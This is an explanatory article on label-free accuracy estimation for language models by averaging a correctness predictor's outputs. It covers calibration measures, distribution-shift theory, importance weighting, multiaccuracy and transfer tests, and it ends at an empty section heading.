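# Estimating a language model's accuracy without labels by averaging predicted correctness

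## The estimation problem and the averaged estimate

Label-free accuracy estimation means estimating how often a model is right on a set of questions when the correct answers aren't available. The problem arises with language models because people want to use them in fields where an answer key is expensive. Fu, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Large Language Model Capabilities without Labeled Test Data*, give medicine and law as examples, since marking an answer there takes professional knowledge. One way to estimate accuracy is to train a second model to predict whether the language model answers each question correctly, and then average those predictions.

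Suppose a team has 1,000 law questions and a language model's answer to each, but no answer key. The team wants to avoid paying lawyers to mark the answers. It also has the same model's results on other tests with answer keys, such as contract problems, tax problems and medical exams. The method uses these results to estimate the model's accuracy on the 1,000 new questions.

The language model whose accuracy the team wants is the *model under test*. The tests with answers are the *source tasks*, and the 1,000 law questions are the *target domain*. For any question x, correctness y(x) is 1 if the model under test answers correctly and 0 if it does not, so accuracy is the mean of y. The second model is the *correctness predictor*, written g, which estimates the probability that y(x) = 1. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues,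 2026) calls such predictors "assessors", and *Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2025) calls them "correctness models".

The problem is older than language models and goes back at least to *Unsupervised Supervised Learning I* (Donmez, Lebanon and Balasubramanian, 2010), which estimated classifiers' error rates from unlabelled data and the known frequency of each label. Suppose 75% of patients are healthy, and a test is equally accurate on the healthy and the sick. If the test declares 65% of the patients healthy, its accuracy must be 80%. *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?* (Deng and Zheng, 2020) later posed the problem for image classifiers, and *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles* (Chen and colleagues, 2021) added the harder task of finding the individual mistakes. Open-ended law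 questions have no known label frequencies, which is one reason to use the model's past record instead.

### From graded source tasks to an estimate

The procedure has five steps.

1. Run the model under test on every question in the source tasks and keep its answers.
2. Grade each answer against the reference answer, which gives a 0 or a 1.
3. Train g on these graded examples.
4. Apply g to each of the n items in the target domain.
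5. Report the mean of the outputs, (1/n) Σ g(x_i). This is the *averaged estimate*.

Grading is easy for multiple-choice questions but harder for summaries or essays, where a metric returns a score on a scale. *Large Language Model Routing with Benchmark Datasets* (Shnitzer, Ou and colleagues, 2023) sets a threshold for each task and counts an answer as right if its score is above it. Xiao and colleagues let the models write free-form answers and had another language model grade them against the reference answers.

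Training usually minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for a single item is −[y log g(x) + (1 − y) log(1 − g(x))]. If g outputs 0.9, the loss is 0.11 when the answer is right and 2.30 when it is wrong. Over a large group of questions that g cannot tell apart, the total loss is smallest when g outputs the share of them that the model under test gets right. This makes it reasonable to treat the output as a probability, at least on questions like those in the source tasks.

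The method for computing g can be very simple. Shnitzer and colleagues turned each question into a vector, so that questions with similar meanings lie close together, and based the prediction for a new question on the five nearest graded ones. (They state the general training problem with cross-entropy, but the nearest-neighbour method only looks up graded questions.) Xiao and colleagues instead fine-tuned a language model with eight billion parameters on close to 10,000 graded answers for each dataset. Each training example contains the question, the name of the model under test, its answer, and a request to reply "yes" or "no" on whether the answer is correct. They use the probability that the tuned model assigns to "yes" as g.

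Suppose g outputs 0.9 for 600 of the 1,000 law questions and 0.4 for the other 400. The outputs sum to 540 + 160 = 700, so the averaged estimate is 700/1,000, or 70%. A real predictor's outputs would spread over the whole range from 0 to 1, but this example uses two values to simplify the arithmetic.

A variant reports the share of items on which g exceeds 0.5, which here would be 60%. Rammouz, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?*, define their general estimate this way, though for two of their trained predictors they average the probabilities. Shnitzer and colleagues tried both methods because probabilities are often inaccurate on unfamiliar tasks even when the yes-or-no predictions remain accurate. But if the probabilities in the law example are exactly right, the true accuracy is 70% and the count is ten points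 too low, because it treats a 0.9 as a certain success and a 0.4 as a certain failure.

Shnitzer and colleagues mainly wanted to pick the best of several language models for a new task, and Rammouz and colleagues mainly wanted to rank domains from easy to hard. A predictor that is ten points too optimistic about everything still puts the models or domains in the right order, but it would give the team with the law questions an accuracy estimate that is ten points too high.

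### What the predictor takes as input

The least demanding input for g is the question alone, because the team can then estimate accuracy before running the model under test on the target domain. Zhou and colleagues describe each question by 19 numbers. Of these, 18 measure how much the question requires things like logical reasoning or knowledge of the natural sciences, and one measures how hard the answer is to guess. A language model assigns the numbers by following written rubrics. With only the question as input, however, g cannot detect when a particular answer is garbled or contradicts itself.

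If g also takes the answer as input, the model under test has to answer every target item first. The input can include part or all of the answer. Xiao and colleagues trained versions of g on the question only, on the question plus the letter of the chosen option, and on the question plus the full response.

Token probabilities carry other information. A language model assigns a probability to each token, or small piece of text, in its answer, and the product of these is the probability of the whole answer. This product shrinks as an answer gets longer, whatever its quality, so researchers often take the T-th root for an answer of T tokens, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) explain in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*. For multiple choice, one can divide each option's probability by the total for all the options, as Fu and colleagues do. If the model assigns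 0.60 to A, 0.10 to B and 0.05 each to C and D, its confidence in A is 0.60/0.80, or 0.75. These methods require access to the model's probabilities, and *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) points out that some models don't provide it.

Internal activations, the numbers a network computes on the way to its output, require the most access. In practice, reading them requires the model's weights, so people outside the company cannot use them for most commercial systems. A small classifier trained on activations is called a *probe*. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) uses probes to study the confidence of language models that make forecasts.

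### Reference grading and judge models

The averaged estimate is easy to confuse with two better-known ways of scoring a model. One is grading against a reference, which compares each answer with a known correct one. This gives the true accuracy on those items, apart from any mistakes in the answer key, but the team cannot do it on its law questions.

A judge model is another language model that is given the question and the answer, but no answer key, and labels the answer right or wrong. The share of answers it labels right is the estimate of accuracy. The judge more or less has to solve the law question itself. A correctness predictor may not need to, because it can learn from the source tasks that the model under test is weak on tax, even if it encodes little tax law.

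The judge's errors also distort the raw share of favourable verdicts. Suppose a judge approves 95% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. It approves 75.5% of all answers when true accuracy is 70%, and 56% when true accuracy is 40%, so the raw share overestimates accuracy by 5.5 points in the first case and 16 in the second. One can correct for this with a labelled sample, but *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that most existing corrections become biased when accuracy in the labelled sample differs from accuracy on the new data.

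The line between judge and predictor isn't always sharp. Rammouz and colleagues prompt general-purpose language models with examples of another model's right and wrong answers, then ask whether that model got a new item right. Calling this a judge or a predictor is partly a matter of taste. The averaged estimate is distinctive because it uses graded past performance and averages probabilities instead of counting verdicts.

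### Measures of the predictor and of the estimate

Every measure below requires the correct answers, so researchers test the method on tasks with known answers and withhold those answers until they have made the estimate. A common design is the *leave-one-task-out test*. Shnitzer and colleagues, for example, took 29 datasets, trained on 28, treated the remaining one as the new task, and repeated this for each dataset.

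The number of correct answers to the law questions varies across the rows of the table, but g's outputs stay the same, so the averaged estimate is 70% in every row.

| Right among the 600 at 0.9 | Right among the 400 at 0.4 | True accuracy | Estimation error | Expected calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 540 | 160 | 70% | 0 points | 0 | 0.15 | 0.79 |
| 480 | 220 | 70% | 0 points | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.64 |
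| 480 | 120 | 60% | 10 points | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.75 |

*Calibration* is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. The predictions in the top row of the table are calibrated, since 90% of the questions at 0.9 are answered correctly and 40% of those at 0.4. *Mean calibration* requires only that the average prediction equal the overall accuracy. In *Calibration: the Achilles heel of predictive analytics*, Van Calster and colleagues (2019) describe it as the weakest of four increasingly strict standards for medical risk models. The middle row meets only this standard, since g's predictions are too high on 600 questions and too low on 400, and the errors cancel. Mean calibration is enough for the averaged estimate. In the 2025 preprint of *General Scales*, Zhou and colleagues call a well-calibrated predictor critical for estimating performance on a whole benchmark, which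 is good practical advice but stricter than the average requires.

Mean calibration can also fail when the individual predictions are informative. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) reports an experiment in which language models estimated their chance of success before attempting each of 1,140 Python tasks. Every model's average prediction was above its true success rate, although most models could distinguish the tasks they would solve from those they would not better than chance. The models stated these predictions themselves, whereas the method here uses a trained predictor, but the averaging works the same way.

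*Expected calibration error* measures miscalibration. One sorts the items into bins by predicted probability, takes the absolute gap in each bin between the average prediction and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. In the middle row the gaps are 0.10 and 0.15, so the result is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.12. Gaps in opposite directions cancel in the averaged estimate but not here, so the averaged estimate's error can be smaller than the expected calibration error on the same items, but never larger. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that the result depends on the choice of bins, and that outputting the overall accuracy for every item can bring it towards zero.

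The *Brier score* penalizes that trick. It is the mean squared difference between prediction and outcome, so lower is better. A prediction of 0.9 contributes 0.01 if the answer is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. With 700 right answers, a predictor that outputs 0.7 for everything scores 0.21, while the one in the top row scores 0.15, although both are perfectly calibrated.

*AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) depends only on the order of g's outputs. It is the probability that g is higher for a randomly drawn right answer than for a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counting as half. Chance is 0.5. Lowering all of g's outputs by 0.2, to 0.7 and 0.2, doesn't change the AUROC in any row, but the averaged estimate drops from 70% to 50%. A high AUROC is therefore no evidence that the average is right. The bottom two rows of the table also show that worse scores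 don't imply a worse estimate, since the row with the worse AUROC, Brier score and calibration error has the perfect estimate.

The natural measure for the estimate itself is the *estimation error*, the absolute difference between estimated and true accuracy in percentage points. Its average over tasks is the *mean absolute error*. For example, errors of 10 points on law, 4 on medicine and 1 on history give a mean absolute error of 5 points. Whether 5 points is good depends on how well a method that needs no training would do. One such method is the *source-average baseline*, which uses the mean accuracy on the source tasks as the estimate, without any information about the target. If the model under test scored 80% on contracts, 75% on tax and 64% on medicine, the baseline for the new law questions is 73%. If the true accuracy is 60%, the baseline is off by 13 points, so the averaged estimate,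 which is off by 10, is only 3 points better despite the training it requires.

The *labelled-sample equivalent* of a method is the number of randomly chosen answers one would have to mark to get an equally precise estimate. If true accuracy is 70%, marking 40 answers gives an estimate that is off by about 6 points on average, and marking 100 reduces this to about 4. A method with a mean absolute error of 6 points would therefore save the team from marking roughly 40 answers, not 1,000. Fu and colleagues reported an average error of 6 points in 2023 for a related estimator, on language models with at most 13 billion parameters. Their figure is an average over many tasks, so the error on one particular set of law questions may be larger or smaller.

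## Theory: when the average equals the true accuracy, and why unlabelled data cannot confirm it

An averaged estimate can be wrong for two reasons. The predictor may have learned the source tasks badly, at least for the kinds of question that make up the target domain. Or it may have learned them well, but the model under test does better or worse on the target questions than on source questions that look just like them. More graded data from the source tasks helps only with the first problem.

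### The two parts of the bias

Let z be whatever the predictor reads about an item, such as the text of the question, a list of ratings or the model's answer. Write η_source(z) for the true chance that the model under test is right on a source item that looks like z, and η_target(z) for the same chance on a target item. If E_target is the average over the target domain, true accuracy is E_target[η_target] and the averaged estimate is E_target[g]. The difference between them is the bias, and adding and subtracting η_source splits it in two:

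bias = E_target[g − η_source] + E_target[η_source − η_target]

The first term is the predictor's *misfit* on the kinds of item in the target domain. The second is *relation shift*, a change in the chance of a right answer among items that match on the features the predictor uses. Under pure *covariate shift*, where only the mix of items changes, the second term is zero. The first term may still be large, because the new mix can contain more of the items that the predictor already fitted poorly.

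In the law example, g outputs 0.9 for 600 questions and 0.4 for the other 400, so the estimated accuracy is 70%. Suppose the model actually answers 80% of the first group and 35% of the second correctly. Then it gets 480 + 140 = 620 of the 1,000 questions right, so its accuracy is 62% and the estimate is 8 points too high.

How the 8 points divide depends on the source tasks. Suppose half of the source questions at 0.9 were short and the model got 95% of them right, while the other half were long and it got 85% right. An output of 0.9 is then perfectly calibrated on the source tasks. But if all 600 law questions at 0.9 are long, g is 5 points above the source accuracy for long questions on 60% of the target domain, which makes 3 points of misfit. Suppose also that source accuracy in the other group is 40%, as g predicts. The remaining 5 points are relation shift, since the model is right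 on 80% of the long law questions instead of 85%, and on 35% of the others instead of 40%.

| True rates in the two groups | True accuracy | Misfit | Relation shift | Bias of the 70% estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% and 40% | 67% | +3 | 0 | +3 |
| 80% and 35% | 62% | +3 | +5 | +8 |
| 80% and 55% | 70% | +3 | −3 | 0 |

The last row is the earlier example, in which the errors cancel. That cancellation depends on the mix of questions. If the next batch has 900 questions in the first group and 100 in the second, and each group's true accuracy is unchanged, the estimate is 85% but the true accuracy is 77.5%. One accurate estimate is therefore weak evidence that the next will be accurate.

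Even an AUROC of 0.5 or 1 does not determine the bias. A predictor that outputs 0.7 for every answer has an AUROC of 0.5, but its average is exactly right if the true accuracy is 70%. A predictor that outputs 0.95 for every right answer and 0.65 for every wrong one has an AUROC of 1, but if the true accuracy is 40%, its average is 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.65 = 0.77, which is 37 points too high.

The source-average baseline is a constant predictor of this sort and uses no information about individual items. Its misfit is zero by construction, and its entire error counts as relation shift, even if only the share of hard questions changed. Relation shift therefore depends on the predictor's inputs as well as on the two domains.

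### How a summary creates relation shift

Most predictors use a summary of the item, such as a vector, a set of ratings or the model's confidence, and different items can share the same summary. Suppose that in every domain the model under test is right on 90% of long questions that depend on a general rule and 70% of those that depend on an exception. The predictor uses the question's length but can't detect which questions involve exceptions. If a quarter of the long source questions do, the model's accuracy on them is 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 70% = 85% overall. If half of the long law questions do, its overall accuracy on those is 80%. The model's chance of being right on any particular question is unchanged, so this is covariate shift when the input is the whole question. When the input is only the length, it is relation shift, which accounts for the drop from 85% to 80% in the law example.

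*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019) gives the general formula for the probability of a label given a summary z. It is the label's average probability over all items that share z, weighted by how often each item occurs in the domain. If those frequencies change, the average usually changes too.

An example from census data shows how large this effect can be. In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) trained a model on people in West Virginia to predict who had a job, deliberately leaving out education. People in Maryland tend to be more educated, so people with the same inputs had different chances of employment in the two states. The model's accuracy was 70% in West Virginia and 61% in Maryland. Adding education to the inputs raised its accuracy in Maryland to 70%.

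Choosing features that look alike in both domains can increase the accuracy lost to relation shift, since those features may leave out information that explains why accuracy differs. Cai and colleagues examined a satellite-image classifier trained to favour features that are hard to tell apart across domains. Compared with ordinary training, this method lost less accuracy to changes in the features but much more to relation shift, and it did no better on the target images overall.

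Tasche (2022), in *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift*, calls covariate shift "fragile" for this reason. Tasche studies how to estimate the share of a class in a new population. Estimating accuracy is the same problem with "right answer" as the class, and Tasche calls the averaged estimate "probabilistic classify and count". The main theorem gives the condition for a summary to preserve covariate shift in general. The summary must be *sufficient*, meaning that once it is known, nothing else about the item changes the chance of the label. Johansson and colleagues had set a stronger condition, that one can reconstruct the whole item from the summary. Tasche's condition allows the summary to drop irrelevant detail, but it is still hard to meet with 19 ratings or a single confidence score.

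Cruder summaries do worse. In an example with one numerical input, Tasche keeps only whether the number exceeds a threshold, then applies the source rates above and below the threshold to the new population. The resulting share is wrong for every threshold, although using the full number would have given the correct share.

Letting the predictor read the full text of each question has a drawback, because η_source(z) is only known for values of z that occur in the source tasks. Johansson and colleagues point out that the target's values are less likely to occur there as the input gets richer. A law question and a medical question may easily have the same ratings for reasoning and knowledge, but they won't have the same full text. The team can therefore compare the domains using a short summary, at the risk that the comparison is false, or use the full text and rely on the predictor's extrapolation.

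### The guarantee under calibration

In the best-known positive result, *Confidence-Based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring* (Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues, 2024) proves that average confidence is an unbiased estimate of accuracy if the scores are perfectly calibrated on the target distribution. This is because the score equals the accuracy within each group of items with the same score, so the averages over all the groups are equal too. The paper also proves that the average converges on the true accuracy as the number of items grows, which requires the items to be independent or nearly so. The theorem is about a classifier's own confidence, but the proof does not depend on where the scores come from, so it applies to g as well.

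In a simulation to check this result, scores were drawn first, and each outcome was then marked correct with a probability equal to its score, so the scores were calibrated by construction. When the mix of scores was changed so that accuracy fell from 89.7% to 83.8%, the average fell with it, without systematic error.

The theorem depends almost entirely on the assumption that the predictions are calibrated on the target domain. Calibration on the source tasks isn't enough, as the long questions in the law example show, and checking calibration on the target domain requires the missing answers. Kivimäki and colleagues restrict their study to covariate shift and grant that no model is perfectly calibrated in practice. The theorem does show that averaging itself introduces no bias.

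In *Suitability Filter*, Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues (2025) use a method closer to the one described here. They train a logistic regression on graded source data to predict whether an image or text classifier is right, then average its outputs over a user's unlabelled data. They prove that the bias of this estimate equals δ, the signed gap between predicted and actual correctness, averaged over all items. Mean calibration is the case where δ = 0.

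Pouget and colleagues ask whether accuracy on the user's data has fallen by more than some margin, which is easier than estimating the accuracy itself. A predictor that is 8 points too optimistic on both the source and the target data still gets the drop right, so only the difference between δ on the source and δ on the target matters. Yet without some knowledge of δ on the target, they can't guarantee a limit on how often the filter wrongly approves a classifier. In their tests, though, the filter approved none of the satellite-image classifiers whose accuracy had dropped by more than 3 points, in about 8,400 runs with no correction for δ.

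### Two worlds with the same unlabelled data

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that no method can do without the assumption. Even with unlimited data, a method would have only the full distribution of source questions with their answers and the full distribution of target questions but not their answers. Without further assumptions, this information determines an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the target only if it also determines the probability of each possible answer to every target question. Anyone who knew those probabilities could build the best possible classifier by picking the most likely answer to each question, so finding the accuracy is in general as hard as finding that classifier.

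The proof uses yes-or-no questions and assumes that two different sets of probabilities for the answers, P and Q, both fit everything we know. Some classifier answers "no" where "yes" is more likely to be correct under P than under Q, and "yes" where it is less likely. This classifier is less accurate under P than under Q, and no amount of unlabelled data can show whether P or Q is correct.

The proof relies on a classifier chosen to suit the argument, so it applies to methods that must work for any classifier. Estimating one fixed model's accuracy can require less information. If the model answers A and the correct answer is either B or C, the team doesn't need to know which, because it only needs the model's average correctness. "As hard as finding the optimal predictor" is therefore too strong for a fixed model, but unlabelled data still cannot confirm the estimate, as the law example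 shows.

The team could have identical files in two cases where the model's accuracy differs. In both, the team has the same graded source tasks, the same 1,000 law questions, the same answers from the model under test and the same outputs from g. In the first case, the model is right on 700 questions, so its accuracy is 70%. In the second, the legislature amended a statute after the developers had trained the model, and 80 of those 700 answers are now wrong, 60 in the group at 0.9 and 20 in the group at 0.4, so accuracy is 62%. Any method that uses only the team's files must give the same estimate in both cases, so it is off by at least 4 points in at least one of them. A broader amendment could make the gap far larger.

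Even if such surprises are rare, reasonable assumptions can conflict. Garg and colleagues contrast covariate shift with *label shift*, in which the frequencies of the labels change but the items within each label look the same. Their example carries over to a correctness predictor. Suppose half of the source answers are right, and the predictor gives a high score to 80% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones. An answer with a high score then has an 80% chance of being right, and one with a low score has a 20% chance. In the target domain, 68% of the answers get a high score.

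Under covariate shift, answers with high scores are still right 80% of the time and answers with low scores 20% of the time. Accuracy is then 0.68 × 80% + 0.32 × 20%, or about 61%, which is also the averaged estimate. Under label shift, right answers still get a high score 80% of the time and wrong answers 20% of the time. Accuracy must then be 80% to produce 68% high scores, because 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 20% = 68%. The same scores therefore support estimates 19 points apart. Covariate shift is the more natural assumption if z describes causes of error, such as the topic of a question, and label shift is more natural if z records symptoms of error, such as hesitant wording in the answer. A predictor that reads both the question and the answer mixes causes and symptoms.

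In the original example, the two classes are overlapping bell curves. Garg and colleagues slightly overstate the result when they say that the two assumptions imply different errors for every classifier. The errors are equal if the classes are equally common in the source and the classifier's decision boundary is exactly halfway between the curves. But a team would still need an assumption or some labels to know that it was in this case.

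### Importance weighting

If the team assumes covariate shift, it can estimate accuracy without a correctness predictor by using *importance weighting*. This method weights each graded source item by w(x) = p_target(x)/p_source(x), which is how many times as common such items are in the target domain as in the source domain. The estimate is the average of w(x) × y(x) over the source items.

Suppose half of the source questions are about tax and half are about contracts, and a model answers 60% of the tax questions and 90% of the contract questions correctly. Its average accuracy on the source questions is 75%. If the target domain is 80% tax and 20% contracts, each tax question gets a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and each contract question a weight of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The weighted accuracy is 0.5 × 1.6 × 60% + 0.5 × 0.4 × 90% = 66%. This equals the model's accuracy on the target domain if its accuracy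 on each topic stays the same.

Real questions don't fall into two types, so one has to estimate the weights. A common method is to train a classifier to tell source items from target items, using equal numbers of each. If the classifier gives an item a 20% chance of coming from the source, its weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4. This method needs no answers from the target domain.

With correct weights, the weighted average converges on E_target[η_source], the average source rate over the target's mix of items. Weighting therefore removes the misfit from the bias formula but not the relation shift, so even perfect weights would give the wrong accuracy in the world with the amended statute. Garg and colleagues note that weighting on a summary instead of the whole item is valid if the summary contains everything relevant to the label, which is the sufficiency condition again.

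The method also fails where the source tasks contain nothing like the target items, because computing the weight would mean dividing by zero. With only a little overlap, the weights exist but are huge, and the estimate becomes unstable. An example by Johansson and colleagues, adapted here to the law questions, shows that no other method can solve this problem without further assumptions. In the source tasks, every short question is about federal law and the model gets it right, while every long question is about state law and the model gets it wrong. The target domain is 80% long federal questions and 20% short state questions. The model's accuracy there is 80% if its success depends on the subject, but 20% if it depends on the length. Both explanations fit the source tasks perfectly, and under either one the chance of success on a given question is the same in both domains, so covariate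 shift holds. The team can at least detect this problem from the unlabelled data, because long federal questions never occurred in the source tasks, but it could not detect the amended statute that way.

### Multiaccuracy

Importance weights are specific to one target domain, so a team with ten new domains has to estimate ten sets. *Universal adaptability* (Kim, Kern and colleagues, 2022) shows how to train a single predictor whose average is accurate for many possible targets, including ones not anticipated during training.

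They choose a collection C of weighting functions and require, for every function c in C, that

|E_source[c(x) × (y − g(x))]| ≤ α

for some small α. In words, the predictor's errors must nearly cancel on the source data under every weighting in the collection. This property is *multiaccuracy*. (Kim and colleagues call it multicalibration, but say in a footnote that theirs is the weaker variant with this other name.) The case in which c is constant is mean calibration on the source tasks.

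Suppose the true importance weight w belongs to C. Averaging over the source with weight w is the same as averaging over the target, so E_source[w × (y − g)] equals E_target[η_source − g]. This is the misfit term with its sign reversed, and multiaccuracy keeps it below α. If w isn't in C, the theorem of Kim and colleagues still bounds the error of the average by the error of the best estimate that uses weights from C, plus α, plus a term for how badly C fits the true weights.

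The training algorithm starts from any predictor, looks for a weighting under which the errors don't cancel, corrects the outputs, and repeats. In the law example, it could find that g is 5 points too high on long source questions and 5 points too low on short ones, and change 0.9 to 0.85 for the long questions and 0.95 for the short ones. This would remove the 3 points of misfit before the team had seen any law questions, but the 5 points of relation shift would remain.

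Kim and colleagues tested the approach on death rates in two American health surveys. Over 15 years, 27.7% of the adults in the source survey died, compared with 17.6% in the target survey, so the source average was off by 10.1 points. An ordinary random forest, trained on the source survey and averaged over the people in the target survey, was off by 1.1 points, a multiaccurate version by 0.5, and importance weighting by 2.4. Multiaccuracy cut the forest's error from 6.0 points to 1.8 among people aged 18 to 24, but raised it from 0.5 to 2.2 among those aged 75 and over.

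The choice of C matters, too. In a second experiment, they estimated voter turnout under artificial shifts of growing strength. A predictor trained with decision-tree weightings did well when the shift also had that form, but had considerable error when a logistic formula generated the shift. The team with the law questions would have to guess the form its shift might take.

Later work widens the range of tasks but keeps the central assumption. *HappyMap* (2023) extends the approach from estimating averages to making predictions and quantifying their uncertainty on unseen targets, and *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) proves a more general version for covariate shift. Neither result covers relation shift, and reweighting old items does not create a new kind of item. Pouget and colleagues therefore recommend multicalibration for targets that are subpopulations of the source, such as borrowers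 with short credit histories in a large set of loans. Law questions are a subpopulation of a broad question bank that includes law. If the source tasks are all medical, law questions are a subpopulation only in terms of some summary, and the method's validity depends on whether that summary is sufficient.

Assumptions can also be about the models instead of the shift. *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles* trains several more models and counts an answer as wrong when most of them disagree with it. The estimate has a guarantee if the additional models are usually right where the original model is right, and are either right or disagree with one another where it is wrong. This condition makes no explicit assumption about the new data and is plausible for many image classifiers, but whether it holds in a new domain again depends on the correct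 answers. If all the models learned the old version of the statute, they would agree on the same 80 outdated answers, and the method would count those answers as right.

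## Transfer tests of predictors that read only the question

Researchers need experiments to measure how large misfit and relation shift are. In a *transfer test*, they train a correctness predictor on some tasks (the source tasks), apply it to others, and compare its outputs with the graded answers there. The simplest predictors read only the question and learn everything else from the source tasks, so the team with the 1,000 law questions could use them to compare several candidate models before running any of the models on those questions.

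### What a question reveals

A question's difficulty, topic and format are clues to whether a model will answer it correctly. A problem that takes six steps is usually harder than a request for a definition. The model may often be wrong on tax questions. A blind guess is right a quarter of the time on a multiple-choice question with four options, but almost never on an open one. The nearest-neighbour predictor of Shnitzer and colleagues uses such clues indirectly, since it assumes that a model performs similarly on questions with similar meanings.

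A predictor can also score well just by recognising which test a question comes from. Suppose half the questions come from a test on which the model scores 85%, and half from one on which it scores 30%. A predictor that outputs 0.85 for every question in the first test and 0.30 for every question in the second has an AUROC of 0.78 and perfect calibration, even though it cannot tell which questions within a test the model is more likely to get right. It would have no basis for its predictions on a third test. Results from a random split, where the training and test questions come from the same sources, are therefore weak evidence of how well a predictor will work in a new domain. Holding out whole tasks or whole benchmarks (published collections of test questions) is more informative.

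### A generic predictor with 100 reference questions

Training a separate predictor for each new language model requires running that model on thousands of source questions. Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo (2024), in *100 instances is all you need*, tried to reduce this to about 100. They trained a single *generic predictor* on many language models with full records. Its input is a description of the question, followed by a list of zeros and ones showing which of 100 fixed reference questions the model under test got right. Applying the predictor to a new model only requires grading that model's answers to the reference questions. These come from the source tasks, so the method needs no answer key for the target domain.

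The larger of their two collections had 37,529 reasoning questions from 22 datasets. They trained and tuned the predictor on OpenAI models up to GPT-3.5, then tested it on four versions of GPT-4. The other collection had 4,285 questions and 30 models from several companies, and they kept the Claude and Llama models back for testing. They described each question by either its embedding (a vector that represents its meaning) or its similarity to each reference question.

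On a random split, the generic predictor ranked questions almost as well as predictors trained on the new model's full record. Reference questions chosen at random worked about as well as ones chosen by clustering or factor analysis. Pacchiardi and colleagues then held out whole kinds of question, such as arithmetic, causal reasoning or law. AUROC generally fell, in at least one case below 0.4, which is worse than chance. On some of these splits even the predictors trained on the full record did poorly, and no method won consistently. On new kinds of question, the embeddings that had worked best on familiar kinds often did worse than a plain average of word vectors.

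Pacchiardi and colleagues suggested that language models of that time might be inherently hard to predict on new kinds of question. They also acknowledged that a better description of the questions might improve the predictions, and their experiment could not show which explanation was right.

### Demand ratings on held-out tasks and benchmarks

The better description came from Zhou and colleagues, a team that included all three of these researchers. They published the study in *Nature* in 2026, but the figures below are from their March 2025 preprint.

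GPT-4o rated each question on 18 demand scales, each running from 0 to "5 or above". Eleven of the scales concern cognitive abilities, five concern fields of knowledge, and two concern how unusual the question is and how much work it takes. For example, a puzzle about where a girl will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away might get a 4 for reasoning about other minds and a 0 for quantitative reasoning. Human annotators also rated 50 questions on each scale, and GPT-4o's agreement with their consensus averaged 0.86 on an index where anything above 0.7 counts as good. Each question also has a 19th number, unguessability, which runs from 0 to 100 and is highest for open questions.

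The test used 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. It covered 15 language models, from the early Babbage-002, which got 10% of the questions right, to OpenAI's o1, which got 84%. For each model, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest (an average of many decision trees) on the 19 numbers, which took about four seconds on a laptop. They compared it with a random forest trained on averaged word embeddings and with an eight-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on the text of the questions. Fine-tuning Llama took about 300 hours on a graphics processor for each model under test.

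They used three splits of the questions: one random, one that held out whole tasks, and one that held out whole benchmarks. In the task split, a predictor tested on the law questions of the benchmark MMLU-Pro might still have trained on its economics questions. Each cell below gives the AUROC and then the expected calibration error, averaged over the 15 models with more weight on the more accurate ones.

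| Input to the predictor | Random split | Held-out tasks | Held-out benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 numbers | 0.839 / 0.011 | 0.810 / 0.022 | 0.747 / 0.037 |
| Word embeddings | 0.805 / 0.032 | 0.740 / 0.047 | 0.480 / 0.114 |
| Full text (fine-tuned Llama) | 0.840 / 0.043 | 0.788 / 0.075 | 0.692 / 0.121 |
| Unusualness, amount of work and unguessability only | 0.742 / 0.006 | 0.701 / 0.045 | 0.644 / 0.089 |

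Predictors given the ratings and predictors given the full text ranked questions equally well on the random split, but those given the ratings held up better on new benchmarks. This weakens the suggestion that the models are unpredictable, since changing how the questions were described made a large difference on the same models. The comparison with the 2024 result is loose because the questions and most of the models had changed.

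The predictor in the bottom row uses only three features, none of which measures reasoning or knowledge. It had the lowest calibration error of all the predictors on the random split, but its error was about fifteen times as large on held-out benchmarks. Good calibration on familiar questions is therefore weak evidence of good calibration on unfamiliar ones.

Zhou and colleagues also tried a single predictor for all 15 models, with the model's identity as an extra input. On held-out benchmarks it had an AUROC of 0.735 and a calibration error of 0.049, slightly worse than separate predictors, although it had 15 times as much training data. A plain logistic regression on the 19 numbers had an AUROC of 0.710 and a calibration error of 0.059.

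The ranking got worse mainly for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. AUROC for these models was 0.05 to 0.11 lower on held-out benchmarks than on held-out tasks, compared with 0.01 to 0.06 lower for the others. Reasoning models were new when Zhou and colleagues ran the test and have since become standard, so the results for these models are the better guide to current systems.

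Zhou and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to gaps in the training data. Some benchmarks, such as one on chemistry, combine demands in ways that are rare in the others, and few questions were hard enough to challenge the best models. They expect a more varied set of source tasks to raise performance on new benchmarks to the level of the random split. Adding source tasks can reduce misfit but not relation shift.

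The questions were also cleaner than those a team is likely to have. Zhou and colleagues started with 21,996 questions and removed about 27% of them. They removed questions that GPT-4o rated as very ambiguous, very subjective or paired with a wrong reference answer, questions on which two grading models disagreed, and a few that lacked usable ratings. A team could not apply all of these filters to its law questions, because some of the filters require the reference answer.

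### Errors that cancel across benchmarks

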